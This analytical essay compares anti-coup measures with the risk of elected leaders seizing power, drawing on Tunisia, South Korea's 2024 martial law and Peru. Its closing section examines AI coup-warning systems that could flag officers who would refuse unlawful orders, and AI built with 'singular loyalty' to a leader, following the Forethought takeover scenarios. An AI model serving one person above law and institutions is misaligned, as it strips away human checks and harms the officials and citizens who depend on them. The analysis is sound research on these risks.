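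On 25 July 2021, after a day of anti-government protests, Saied announced on television that he was suspending parliament for thirty days and dismissing the prime minister. He cited Article 80 of the constitution, which gave the president emergency powers but required parliament to stay in session throughout the emergency. The article also gave the constitutional court a role in deciding whether the emergency should continue, but the court did not exist because politicians had never agreed on its judges. Crowds celebrated in the streets. Soldiers surrounded the parliament building, and early the next morning they turned away its speaker, Rached Ghannouchi.

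Saied extended the thirty-day suspension indefinitely in August and took the power to rule by decree in September. In March 2022 members of the suspended parliament met online and voted to cancel his measures, and he dissolved parliament the same day. That July, voters approved a new constitution that he had largely written and that greatly expanded his powers. Less than a third of the electorate took part. Prosecutors brought some of his critics before military courts. He won a second term in October 2024 with about 90 percent of the vote, after the authorities had jailed or disqualified most of his serious rivals. In 2025 a court sentenced dozens of people, including prominent opposition politicians, to long prison terms for conspiring against the state.

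Saied therefore began with a self-coup and continued with new rules, decrees and prosecutions. He needed the army most on the first night. Grewal gives two reasons why it obeyed him. The army had been neglected, so even a small favor, such as one ministry, was a major gain for its officers. They had also learned to stay out of politics, and thought refusing an order from the elected commander-in-chief would be political. One general told Grewal that to say "no, this is unconstitutional" would have been "intervention into the political arena".

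A retired or serving general has an obvious reason to attribute the army's obedience to professional duty rather than promotions. The suspension was also popular, and Saied could cite an article of the constitution, so a more political army might have obeyed him too. But people who design defenses against coups want soldiers to reason just as the general did. After soldiers had closed the parliament, the State Department certified to Congress that Tunisia's army was still apolitical and professional. The United States cut its military aid gradually, and only by half.

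If coup-proofing helped Saied, he inherited most of it from Bourguiba and Ben Ali. Both dictators had kept the army weak to protect themselves, and the habits its officers formed as a result persisted through ten years of democracy.

### Evidence from other new democracies

Grewal compared Tunisia with Egypt. Egypt's earlier rulers had given the army money and political power, and the army overthrew President Morsi in 2013. Grewal conducted 140 interviews in each country, then checked whether the contrast held more widely. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* summarizes the results.

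Grewal finds that dictators can protect themselves from coups by making the army so comfortable that it does not want to seize power, or so weak that it cannot. Using military budgets as a rough measure of the two strategies, he estimates that either one cuts a dictator's yearly risk of a coup from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The strategies have very different effects if the country later becomes a democracy. Across 80 such transitions between 1950 and 2010, democracies that inherited the most powerful armies had a 40 percent chance of falling to a coup within ten years, compared with under 10 percent for those that inherited the weakest. But incumbent takeovers were about three times as likely with weak armies as with powerful ones.

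This is the closest thing to a measured trade-off between the two dangers, and a rough calculation shows which side is larger. Suppose a new democracy with a powerful army has a chance x of an incumbent takeover in its first ten years. With a weak army the chance is 3x. The weak army therefore reduces the risk of a coup by at least 30 percentage points and increases the risk of a takeover by 2x, so the two effects cancel only if x is at least 15 percent. The chance of a takeover with a weak army would then be 45 percent, which is higher than even the chance of a coup with a powerful one. A new democracy is probably still better off with a weak army, as Grewal himself believes. (The calculation simply adds the risks together, and it leaves out civil wars, which were also about three times likelier with weak armies.)

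The comparison is limited as evidence about coup-proofing because countries with weak armies differ from those with powerful ones in many other ways, such as how often they go to war, and some of those differences may also affect elected leaders. It also measures how earlier dictators treated the army, so it cannot show what happens when an elected president starts promoting loyal officers or sets up a new guard.

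Grewal's *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups* uses a new cross-national dataset of how armies behaved when presidents attempted self-coups. He argues that a politicized army makes a self-coup harder because the president also has to win its consent, while an apolitical army makes one easier because its officers are used to obeying. The armies of Guatemala in 1993 and Indonesia in 2001 both had a history of involvement in politics, and both refused to support a self-coup. Giving generals more political power would still be a poor remedy, because politicized armies are also the most likely to seize power for themselves.

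### Weighing the two risks

Whether a defense is worth having also depends on how old the democracy is. Svolik puts the yearly risk of a coup at 1 in 33 for a young democracy and 1 in 200 for an old one. A measure that halves the risk would therefore lower the yearly risk by about 1.5 percentage points in the young democracy, but only 0.25 points in the old one.

The possible harm doesn't shrink in the same way, because Svolik found no similar drop in the risk of a takeover. Suppose that this risk is 1 percent a year at any age, and that the measure raises it by half because it gives the president a more obedient army. Both numbers are invented. The results would be:

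| Yearly risk | Young democracy | Old democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coup, without the measure | 3.03% | 0.50% |
| Coup, with the measure | 1.52% | 0.25% |
| Takeover, without the measure | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Takeover, with the measure | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Both, without the measure | 4.03% | 1.50% |
| Both, with the measure | 3.02% | 1.75% |

The same measure makes the young democracy safer and the old one less safe. In the young democracy, it would do more harm than good only if it raised the yearly risk of a takeover from 1 percent to more than about 2.5 percent. In the old one, it would do more harm than good if it raised that risk above 1.25 percent. Even preventing every coup would lower the old democracy's overall yearly risk by only half a percentage point.

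No study appears to have measured how much any anti-coup measure raises the risk of a takeover, so we don't know whether the real increase is above or below these limits. Researchers could estimate it mostly from existing data. For example, they could match De Bruin's records of security forces against Goldsmith's list of self-coups and check whether presidents who create a new guard are more likely to attempt a self-coup afterwards. Gradual takeovers would be harder to study this way.

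The calculation also treats a coup and a takeover as equally bad, but a takeover may do less damage. Hungarian voters could still remove Orbán after sixteen years, while a military government seldom lets its citizens vote it out. If an average takeover does half as much damage as an average coup, the old democracy could tolerate twice as large an increase in the risk of a takeover.

Old democracies' coup risk may be as low as 1 in 200 partly because of the defenses they already have, so removing those defenses could raise it. The numbers are a better guide to whether an old democracy should add a new defense than to whether it should remove an existing one, since it would gain little from a new defense and could lose more.

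Most evidence on coup-proofing also comes from autocracies, where coups are the main danger to the ruler. Koga cites Svolik's finding that coups removed 205 of the 303 dictators who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A dictator who purges his army often has no independent parliament left to close. An elected president has one, but he may also need it to approve senior appointments and fund a new guard, and an officer he dismisses can go to court or to the press. Coup-proofing may therefore be harder in a democracy, and researchers can't assume that it has the same effects there.

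### The case for protecting leaders from coups

Anti-coup measures could even lower the risk that an elected leader seizes more power, because fear of a coup can push him to do so. *Coup d'État and Democracy* finds that democratic limits on executive power do not reduce the number of coup attempts, but that attempts against democracies are much more likely to succeed. Its explanation is that a leader bound by such limits cannot easily repress his rivals. If so, a president who expects a coup has a selfish reason to remove the limits. Bermeo's reading of Correa in Ecuador fits this. A president who felt safe might have less need to concentrate power, although Saied did so without seeming to fear his army at all.

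Another possible objection to anti-coup measures is that they also stop "good coups", in which soldiers remove a leader who is destroying democracy and then restore it. This happened in Niger, where an elected president took over within about fourteen months of the coup against President Tandja. There is some evidence that elections after coups have become more common. *Unwelcome Change* (Waldner and Lust, 2018) cites research by Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans which finds that recent coups are likely to give way to elections within five years.

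But an election after a coup does not always restore democracy. In Guinea, Colonel Mamady Doumbouya, who led the coup against President Condé, oversaw a new constitution with a seven-year presidential term and won the presidency in December 2025. Egypt's Abdel Fattah al-Sisi led the army when it removed Morsi, became president the following year, and has governed since 2019 under amendments that let him stay until 2030. The Loop's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies* describes a similar pattern in Algeria, where a 1996 constitutional amendment gave the president extensive power over the legislature four years after a coup. *Are Coups Good for Democracy?* (Derpanopoulos and colleagues, 2016) found that coups against dictators more often produced another dictatorship than a democracy.

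A failed coup may leave the leader stronger, as in Turkey. Cleary and Öztürk's *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* compares Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela, and argues that opponents' choices, including irregular attempts to remove the leader, significantly affected whether democracy survived. In Venezuela, officers and business leaders removed Hugo Chávez for two days in April 2002. After returning to office, he purged the army and could describe his opponents as coup-makers for the rest of his life. It would therefore be reckless to leave elected presidents exposed to coups in the hope that soldiers will remove only the bad ones.

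Civilian control of the army is also valuable in itself. Voters cannot remove a general who decides which of their president's orders to carry out, and an army that blocks an unlawful order this year may block a lawful one next year because it dislikes the policy. The Tunisian general was right to see a danger in refusing, because there was no constitutional court and he and his colleagues would have had to decide for themselves what the constitution meant and enforce their answer with troops.

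## What has stopped leaders who tried to take over?

Tunisia's soldiers sealed parliament before it could meet, so their generals had only the president's order to follow. South Korea's generals were nearly in the same position on the night of 3 December 2024, but the National Assembly voted before troops could stop it. There, as in most closely studied cases, the people who stopped the leader were legislators, judges, voters and subordinates who refused his orders. Two of the anti-coup defenses under President Yoon's control acted on his behalf, and none of them stopped him.

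### The night of 3 December 2024

For months, the opposition Democratic Party had used its majority in the Assembly to block Yoon's bills and try to impeach his officials, and it was fighting him over the next year's budget. Shortly before 10:30 p.m., he appeared on television without warning and declared martial law, South Korea's first since 1980. He had called 11 Cabinet members to his office beforehand. Several of them later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

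Both sides moved within minutes. At 10:40 p.m. the Democratic Party called an emergency session, and its leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his drive to the Assembly and urged lawmakers and protesters to join him. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's party, also headed for parliament and called for an end to martial law, according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. At about the same time, Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung, head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, phoned the national police chief and asked him to locate certain politicians. Martial law took effect at 11 p.m. and banned all political activity.

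The lawmakers hurried because the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demands it. That meant 151 of the 300 had to reach the chamber. Police were blocking the gates, so some members climbed the fences. At around 12:25 a.m., helicopters began landing special forces on the grounds, and soldiers smashed a window to get into the main building. Aides piled furniture in the hallways, and people inside set off fire extinguishers to hold the soldiers back.

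Speaker Woo Won-shik reached the chamber at about 12:35 and opened the session at 12:47, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. The vote came at 1:02, with 39 more members present than the law required. The Korea Times (2024) reported that armed soldiers began to withdraw over the next hour.

By then, special forces had been in the building for more than half an hour. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, told a parliamentary hearing a week later that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the door and "drag out the lawmakers who are inside". Michigan Public reported that Kwak said he did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command, which guards Seoul, later testified that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

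Kwak did send the troops, and he has since gone on trial for his part in the attempt, so he has good reason to stress what he refused to do. But the Constitutional Court took a similar view of the army as a whole in its ruling on Yoon's removal, crediting the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The vote made it much easier to disobey. Before it passed at 1 a.m., an officer who doubted the decree had only his own reading of the constitution to go by, like the Tunisian general. Afterwards he could point to a majority of the Assembly and a clause that every Korean lawyer could look up. The vote was the kind of shared signal that Weingast thinks people need to resist together. It didn't end the attempt at once, however. Yoon accepted it only at 4:27 a.m., and a Defense Ministry inquiry described by Financial News (2026)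 found that the Martial Law Command kept looking for more units to deploy even after the vote.

### The agency that watched the army

The Defense Counterintelligence Command was the closest thing South Korea had to Arvenia's anti-coup office. On 3 December it sent troops to the Assembly and the National Election Commission and ran teams assigned to detain politicians, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Counterintelligence Command to be dissolved in reform drive*. Kim Dae-woo, one of its senior officers, testified that at about 10:45 p.m. he heard Yeo mention 200 police and military investigators whose help had been requested in advance. The Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Officer Testifies* also reports that Kim testified to sending officers to the Assembly around midnight on Yeo's orders. Yeo had asked him whether an army bunker in Seoul had room for detainees.

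In 1979, Chun Doo-hwan used the Command's predecessor, which he headed, to seize power after the assassination of President Park Chung-hee. An agency that was supposed to catch disloyal officers has now taken part in both a coup and a self-coup.

The Command may also have helped Yoon choose his commanders. Special prosecutors have charged Yeo with abuse of power over files on the army's generals, which The Asia Business Daily says recorded their hometowns, political leanings and ties to what is now the ruling party. The prosecutors allege that between March and September 2024 his staff reviewed appointments assuming that the three commanders who later led the martial law operation would stay in their posts. They also accuse him of blocking the promotion of generals who opposed martial law.

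Yeo denies that he was preparing for martial law. He says a former defense minister ordered the document, which the minister denies (Financial News, *'DCC Blacklist' Yeo In-hyung*, 2026). Yeo also points out that one of the document's candidates to chair the Joint Chiefs of Staff was a general who had objected to martial law. If the prosecutors prove their case, it would show that loyalty checks were used to prepare an army for a self-coup, which is much more direct evidence than research on coup-proofing has produced so far.

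It would also show how unreliable such checks are. Kwak was one of the three commanders the alleged plan relied on, and by his account he balked at the crucial order. Some of the Command's staff hesitated too. One of its division heads told parliament that its legal officers had objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers, and that he had then told his teams to stay out of the building.

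South Korea dissolved the Defense Counterintelligence Command on 3 August 2026. Two smaller bodies took over much of its work, Herald Business' *Defense Counterintelligence Command dissolved after 49 years as two successor bodies launch* reports. The ministry planned to halve the staff to about 1,500, end the monitoring of political trends and require the new counterintelligence body to report regularly to the Assembly. One officer complained to The Korea Herald that the plan concentrated supervision under the defense minister, but a ministry official said the new compliance body would be independent of him. The officer's concern was reasonable, since Yoon's defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received 30 years in prison for his role in the attempt.

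### Guards and judges

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024 with 204 votes, four more than it needed. In early January, the Presidential Security Service, which guards the president, turned away investigators who came to his residence with a court warrant for his arrest. Its preparations included barbed wire and human-chain drills, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence*. Investigators came back twelve days later with far more police, and most of the guards did not resist. In July 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that legitimate security work could not justify what the guards had done. It upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for using the guards to block his arrest, bypassing his Cabinet, and falsifying documents.

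The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. All eight judges agreed, including the conservatives, as International IDEA's *Constitutional Court upholds President Yoon's impeachment* (2025) notes. But the court had only six judges when the Assembly impeached him, and removal takes six votes, so a single dissent would have saved him. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, the acting president, refused to fill the three empty seats. The Assembly impeached him as well, and his successor filled two of them. Even a court that takes no orders from the president can depend on his colleagues to appoint its judges. (An appeals court later sentenced Han to 15 years for helping to make the declaration of martial law look procedurally proper.)

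On 19 February 2026, a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The judges refused to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, because that might deter a future president from using the army in a real emergency. They required proof that Yoon had meant to use force to stop a constitutional body from working, and they found that proof in his decision to send soldiers to the Assembly. They also acknowledged that the constitution offers no good way out of a deadlock between president and parliament.

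Yoon says he only meant to warn the opposition. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

### Peru in December 2022

Pedro Castillo won Peru's presidency in 2021. Congress had twice failed to remove him for "permanent moral incapacity", a vague ground in the constitution, and it planned a third vote for 7 December 2022. Shortly before noon that day, Castillo announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, would rule by decree until new elections and would reorganize the courts. Peru's constitution lets a president dissolve Congress only after it has denied confidence to two cabinets, and Congress had not done so.

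Castillo had no force to back his announcement. Ministers resigned, and the army and police jointly declared that they would not support a breach of the constitution. Congress brought its session forward, and 101 of its 130 members voted to remove him. He left the palace by car, but his police escort received orders to detain him and drove him to a police station. His vice president, Dina Boluarte, became president that afternoon. In November 2025, Peru's Supreme Court sentenced him to almost eleven and a half years in prison for conspiring to commit rebellion.

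Fujimori had made nearly the same announcement in 1992, but the army and most of the public supported him. Only about 30 percent of Peruvians approved of Castillo, though even fewer approved of Congress. The army's response decided both cases on the first day. Congress had no way to enforce its objections in 1992, but in 2022 it could vote Castillo out because nobody stopped it from meeting.

Castillo's escort is the closest example of a leader's own guards being used against him. It belonged to the national police, whose commanders had already refused to support him. South Korea's Presidential Security Service answers directly to the president, which may help explain why it shielded Yoon for twelve days.

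After Castillo was stopped, Peru's security forces killed dozens of people in the protests that followed. Congress itself went on to weaken courts and oversight bodies, which shows that a legislature can defend itself against a president without defending democracy.

### Takeovers with no single night to resist

Opponents cannot physically block a leader who takes over by replacing judges and redrawing districts. It is also harder to say how often such leaders fail, because researchers have mostly studied countries where democracy had already declined a long way. Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, looked for attempts whether or not they succeeded. She counts an elected leader as aggrandizing if, at about the same time, he becomes less accountable both to other parts of the state, such as courts and parliament, and to voters and opponents. A leader who weakens only one of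 these kinds of accountability may just be experimenting with institutions.

Laebens found cases using V-Dem's ratings of individual institutions instead of its overall democracy score. A country qualifies if at least one of five ratings for courts, parliament and oversight bodies falls significantly within five years, and at least one of seven ratings for the media, civic groups and elections does too. It must also have been a democracy when the leader first won office.

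This method produced 26 cases between 1989 and 2019, and only a minority ended in an incumbent takeover. In most of the 26, the leader lost office, "either via democratic institutional procedures or otherwise". "Otherwise" includes irregular removals, so some of these leaders failed without democracy surviving. But the method misses leaders whose opponents stopped them before any rating fell. Boese and colleagues' gloomier result covers only countries whose overall score had already dropped substantially.

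*What halts democratic erosion?*, by Melis Laebens and Anna Lührmann (2021), examines three countries where erosion stopped before democracy broke down: Benin from 2007 to 2012, Ecuador from 2008 to 2010 and South Korea from 2008 to 2016. Parliaments, courts, civic groups, journalists, and rivals inside and outside the ruling party all helped stop it, but no single institution was responsible in all three countries. They succeeded when a firm constraint, such as a term limit or an independent court, coincided with an economic downturn or public anger over corruption, so the leader faced several pressures at once.

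South Korea is the clearest of the three cases. In 2016 journalists revealed that President Park Geun-hye had let a friend with no official post influence state business. Huge crowds demanded her resignation, members of her own party helped impeach her, and the Constitutional Court removed her in March 2017. Other studies suggest that once backsliding has begun, a legislature can do very little without the help of something like a major scandal.

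### How opponents choose their tactics

Opponents of a slow takeover have to decide whether to resist without knowing what the leader intends. Suppose Arvenia's president bypasses parliament with a decree on fuel prices. If his opponents accept the decree and it was the first step of a takeover, they may regret not resisting when they were strongest. If they treat it as a takeover and it wasn't one, they may waste their resources or provoke him into going further.

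Cleary and Öztürk divide the possible responses by their aim. A moderate response tries to block a particular act and buy time until the next election, while a radical one tries to force the leader out before his term ends. A lawsuit or protest against a decree is moderate. A lawsuit to ban the ruling party is radical, and so is a protest calling on the army to depose the president.

In the five countries Cleary and Öztürk study, radical opposition tactics made breakdown worse in Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand, while more moderate ones helped to sustain democracy in Ecuador and, for years, in Bolivia. Venezuela's opposition parties, for example, boycotted the 2005 legislative election and left Chávez's allies with every seat. They also recognize that opponents abandon moderation because the losses from a leader's many small steps add up.

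Five cases can't show whether radical tactics help the leader win or whether opponents turn to them because he is already winning and moderate tactics no longer work. Early removal also isn't always harmful. South Koreans removed two presidents before their terms ended, both by lawful impeachment, and both times an election followed within sixty days. Peru's Congress also used a lawful procedure, but it tried repeatedly to remove Castillo before he had openly attacked the constitution, and its third attempt appears to have prompted his announcement. Much seems to depend on whether opponents wait for a violation that people outside their own party also recognize.

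### Do would-be autocrats defeat themselves?

In *Democracy in Trouble*, Williamson, Akor and Edgell compared five democracies that survived executive aggrandizement with four similar ones that did not. India appears in both groups because it recovered from Indira Gandhi's emergency rule in the 1970s but, by V-Dem's measure, broke down under Narendra Modi. The comparison let them look for what the survivors had that the others lacked, which Laebens and Lührmann could not do because all three of their cases survived.

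| Study | Democracy survived | Democracy broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Laebens and Lührmann | Benin, Ecuador, South Korea | None included |
| Cleary and Öztürk | Ecuador, and Bolivia until 2019 | Thailand, Turkey, Venezuela |
| Williamson and colleagues | Bulgaria, Ecuador, India (1970s), Slovenia, South Korea | Hungary, India (2010s), Sri Lanka, Turkey |

South Korea and Hungary are the closest match. Both had been democracies for more than 15 years when their leaders began to undermine them, and they scored almost the same on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, at 0.84 and 0.86. Leaders in the two groups of countries used nearly the same methods. In all nine cases they restricted the media and civic groups, and in many they also changed the constitution or filled oversight bodies with loyalists.

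The leaders did differ in how well they avoided crises. Williamson and colleagues found that in every country where democracy survived, the leader made critical errors. Economic mismanagement or corruption set off protests, and his poor response made things worse. Each leader overestimated his popularity, underestimated the institutions that could still check him, and lost office through an election or impeachment. Where democracy broke down, leaders mostly avoided such a crisis or shifted the blame to minorities and other supposed enemies.

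Yoon, who came after the period they studied, fits this description well. But it is much easier to recognize a decision as a mistake after it has failed. If only 140 lawmakers had reached the chamber that night, historians might now describe his late-night announcement as clever timing. Successful leaders also make mistakes. Erdoğan's party lost its majority in June 2015 and recovered it in a repeat election five months later. A fair test would have to identify errors without knowledge of the outcome, which a historian who already knows that Park fell and Erdoğan did not can hardly do.

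A leader's mistakes and the checks on his power can combine to stop a takeover. Castillo lost the presidency after his blunder because Congress could still vote him out and the police would still arrest him. Suppose, hypothetically, that a leader has a 20 percent chance each year of making a serious mistake, and that his opponents have a 50 percent chance of removing him when he does. He then has about a 65 percent chance of losing office within ten years. If he weakens the courts and the press until his opponents' chance of removing him after a mistake is only 10 percent, the figure falls to 18 percent. If the checks stay strong but better advice halves his mistakes, it falls to 40 percent. The finding that leaders blundered in the democracies that survived is therefore no reason to think checks are unimportant, but it does suggest that checks often need a leader's mistake to work.

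### What the successful checks had in common

The people who stopped these leaders either did not answer to them or refused their orders. In Brazil, too, two of the three service chiefs refused to back Jair Bolsonaro's plan to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election, and the courts later convicted him. The two groups also depended on each other. In South Korea, Kwak's soldiers could have prevented the Assembly's 190 votes by clearing the chamber first, and his refusal would only have delayed Yoon if no members had been inside to vote.

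Refusal by subordinates matters most in a self-coup, because the leader needs many people to do something plainly unlawful within a few hours. (He would need fewer if AI systems could do their jobs.) In a slow takeover, few subordinates receive such an order; a clerk who processes a judge's early retirement, for example, is applying a statute. Stopping the leader therefore depends more on elections, courts and journalists, and they usually need years.

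These conclusions rest on a small number of countries. Ecuador is in all three comparative studies, and South Korea and Turkey are each in two, so the studies support one another less than they would if their samples didn't overlap. The outcomes also change. South Korea was one of the survivors, but eight years after Park's impeachment its president sent soldiers into parliament. Voters in Hungary, one of the failures, have since removed Orbán.

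A narrow escape does not show that a check is reliable. In Seoul in December 2024, the National Assembly voted to lift martial law less than forty minutes after soldiers broke into its building. Many of the officers who hesitated had grown up with memories of Chun Doo-hwan's military rule and knew that courts had later convicted him for his coup. An army without that history might have moved faster.

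## Whom does an AI coup-warning system protect when the executive holds it?

Kwak Jong-keun, one of the commanders President Yoon relied on for martial law, says he refused the most important order he was given. The files that the Defense Counterintelligence Command allegedly kept on generals gave little indication that he would, but an AI system that had read years of his messages might have predicted his refusal. A lawful president could use such a system to find a general who was plotting against him, but Yoon could have used it to replace Kwak with someone more likely to obey.

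No government appears to have announced that it uses AI to warn its leader of coups. But some agencies already monitor their staff closely, and researchers have begun to work out what a leader could do with more capable systems.

### What the system would do

Suppose Arvenia's president connects an AI strategic advisor to his anti-coup office. Human counterintelligence officers can read only a small share of what officials write, so they usually start with a suspect. The AI system can read everyone's emails and chats from the start, and check the records of who opened which file or entered which building. It looks for sudden changes, such as two commanders who stop using their official phones in the same week.

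The system then estimates how likely each person is to join a plot. Because a coup needs several units, it also maps which officers trust one another and whom the others would follow. It can use that map to forecast, for example, which battalions would join the head of the presidential guard if he defected. Finally, it recommends countermeasures, such as transferring one officer, promoting another or stationing a second unit near the capital.

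Rulers did all of this before computers, as Quinlivan found in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. But they needed large security agencies, whose members could also plot. With AI, a small office could watch every officer all the time. (The president would still have to trust the system's developers, who could give it a secret loyalty to someone else.)

A coup-warning system run by the president's office would not protect against a self-coup, because even if it detected the preparations, it would report them to the president. On the night of 3 December 2024, for example, a presidential system that monitored South Korean officials' calls could have picked up Yeo In-hyung's request that the police locate politicians, but the alert would have gone to President Yoon.

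### Plotters and refusers leave similar records

The president can use the same system to identify officers who might plot against him and officers who would refuse an unlawful order. A colonel who wants to overthrow him resembles one who would refuse to close parliament, because neither puts personal loyalty to the president first and both want to know what other commanders think.

| What the records show | If the officer is plotting | If the officer would refuse an unlawful order |
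|---|---|---|
| Private criticism of the president | He has a motive | He thinks the president is exceeding his powers |
| Questions to a military lawyer | He wants a justification for a coup | He wants to know which orders he must obey |
| Meetings with opposition legislators | He is looking for civilian partners | He is reporting a concern |
| Frequent talks with other commanders | He is recruiting them | He is asking whether they share his doubts |
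| Slow replies to the president's office | He is holding his troops back | He is reluctant to carry out an instruction |

Plotters have to prepare, while an officer who would refuse an order may do nothing unusual until it arrives, so a system that looked only for preparations would confuse the two less often. But most countries have had too few plots to train a program on, and careful plotters hide what they are doing. Designers will therefore be tempted to rely on opinions and friendships, which leave far more data.

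In an example with invented numbers, 5 of Arvenia's 1,000 senior officers and officials are plotting a coup, 100 others would refuse an unlawful order, and 895 would do neither. The system flags 80 percent of the plotters, 40 percent of the refusers and 5 percent of everyone else. Its list then has 89 names, made up of 4 plotters, 40 refusers and 45 others. If the president dismisses all 89, he removes four of the five plotters, but he also reduces the number of people who would refuse an unlawful order from 100 to 60.

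If the system flagged refusers no more often than anyone else, its list would have 54 names, only 5 of them refusers. This is a large improvement, but whether the president wants it depends on his plans. A president who intends to obey the constitution loses good officers because of the 40 refusers wrongly flagged now, while one who intends to close parliament may find those 40 the most useful names on the list. An honest president could also do harm by accident, because he sees 89 people marked as disloyal and can't easily tell which kind of disloyalty each one represents.

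### What agencies monitor now

The best-documented monitoring is at the FBI. In a budget request to Congress, the FBI (2026) sought $11.4 million to run software that would capture and analyze "all employee activity" on its networks. A second module would use "advanced analytics" to find unusual behavior that might indicate an insider threat. The request also included $7 million for digital watermarks, which hide a marker in emails and documents so that investigators can trace a leak, even from a photograph of a screen, to an employee or group of employees.

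This is close to the first job of a coup-warning system, but the request describes "advanced analytics", which may or may not involve AI, and gives security as its purpose. It cites an executive order on protecting classified networks that Barack Obama signed in 2011. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the FBI's New Push to Track Leaks and Monitor Employees*, an opinion column, reports that the FBI had already awarded a five-year, $7 million contract for such software in December 2025. The column connects the monitoring to news stories about the personal conduct of FBI director Kash Patel. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, a senator asked Patel whether he had ordered polygraph tests to find the sources of those stories. Patel replied that career staff follow a 30-year-old review process for leaks.

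The column doesn't show that anyone used the software to protect Patel, but a watermark works the same way whether an employee leaks a military secret or evidence of a director's misconduct.

Claims that officials have used AI to look for political disloyalty are less certain. According to Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, Trump appointees told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team led by Elon Musk, was using AI to monitor staff. DOGE was supposedly looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk in programs such as Microsoft Teams. The story relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not confirm that anyone had put the AI to use. The EPA later said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but did not directly say whether it was using AI to monitor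 its workers.

The privacy organization EPIC (2025) opened an investigation into the reported monitoring at the EPA and similar reports about the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its announcement relied on press reports, so it is not independent evidence that the monitoring happened.

Even an unconfirmed report can change how people behave. One manager reportedly warned staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Officials who believe someone is reading their messages are less likely to ask a colleague whether an order seems lawful. Each may then assume they would have to refuse alone, which is the coordination problem Weingast describes.

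Rozenshtein (2025) states in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. DOGE later asked employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that a program that can do this can also assess loyalty or dissent. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that DOGE used AI to do this.

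### Replacing the people who refuse

A warning system could help a leader carry out his own takeover as well as survive a coup. The argument is that AI replaces the officials who would refuse him, gives him better plans than his opponents have, and provides enough labor to use powers he already has on paper. The first two claims come mainly from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. The study deals with future systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and hacking.

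Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Forethought argues that AI could remove that need if leaders replaced soldiers and civil servants with systems that have a singular loyalty, meaning they are openly built to obey one person or small group ahead of any law or institution. In one of its scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put his directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press objects, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it.

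*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains how replacing human staff with AI could remove reasons to refuse illegal orders. American officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and they may face prosecution under a later president if they obey. They also have their own moral and political beliefs. An AI system need not have any of these reasons to refuse. Chun Doo-hwan's conviction may have made some South Korean officers hesitate, but a court cannot imprison an AI system.

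O'Keefe and colleagues also expect fewer leaks when AI does government work, because developers will build these systems to keep secrets. Human employees leaked the Pentagon Papers and exposed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. An official with something to hide would therefore have a reason to give the work to AI.

A warning system could help the leader long before AI replaces many people, because it can help him choose which people to use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that closing Arvenia's parliament takes 20 people, and that any one of them can stop it by refusing:

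| What the president does | People who must obey | Each person's chance of refusing | Chance that all obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the people now in post | 20 | 10% | 12% |
| Replaces 15 of them with AI that always obeys | 5 | 10% | 59% |
| Uses the warning system to choose 20 more reliable people | 20 | 2% | 67% |
| Does both | 5 | 2% | 90% |

In this example, choosing people well helps the president slightly more than replacing three quarters of them. In practice, one person can rarely stop an operation alone, and people often copy one another. If the first public refusal encourages others, a system that removes the person most likely to refuse first is even more useful to him.

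Forethought does not expect singular loyalty by default, because it thinks lawmakers and the public will press for government AI that follows the law. O'Keefe and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think developers will optimize these systems for obedience to the president unless the law requires otherwise. Much depends on hard cases, since a developer might train a military system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. President Saied's order to close Tunisia's parliament would have been a hard case because he cited an article of the constitution to justify it.

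### Better plans than the opposition

Exclusive access means that a few people have sole use of AI capabilities that nobody else can match. Forethought describes how a head of state might use it to carry out a self-coup:

- He cites national security to bring all advanced AI development under one new agency, and keeps its best systems for himself. They are better than any human at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis.
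- His party wins landslide victories with messages that the AI has fitted to each group of voters.
- He uses AI to watch the population and to choose which opponents to take to court.
- His systems carry out a cyberattack on vital infrastructure. He blames a foreign country and invokes emergency powers.
- Once few effective checks remain, he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

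Most of this is executive aggrandizement, with a self-coup only at the end, so Arvenia's anti-coup office would never raise an alarm. The leader also needs very little from the army until the last day, and by then his opponents may be too weak to take advantage if soldiers refuse orders.

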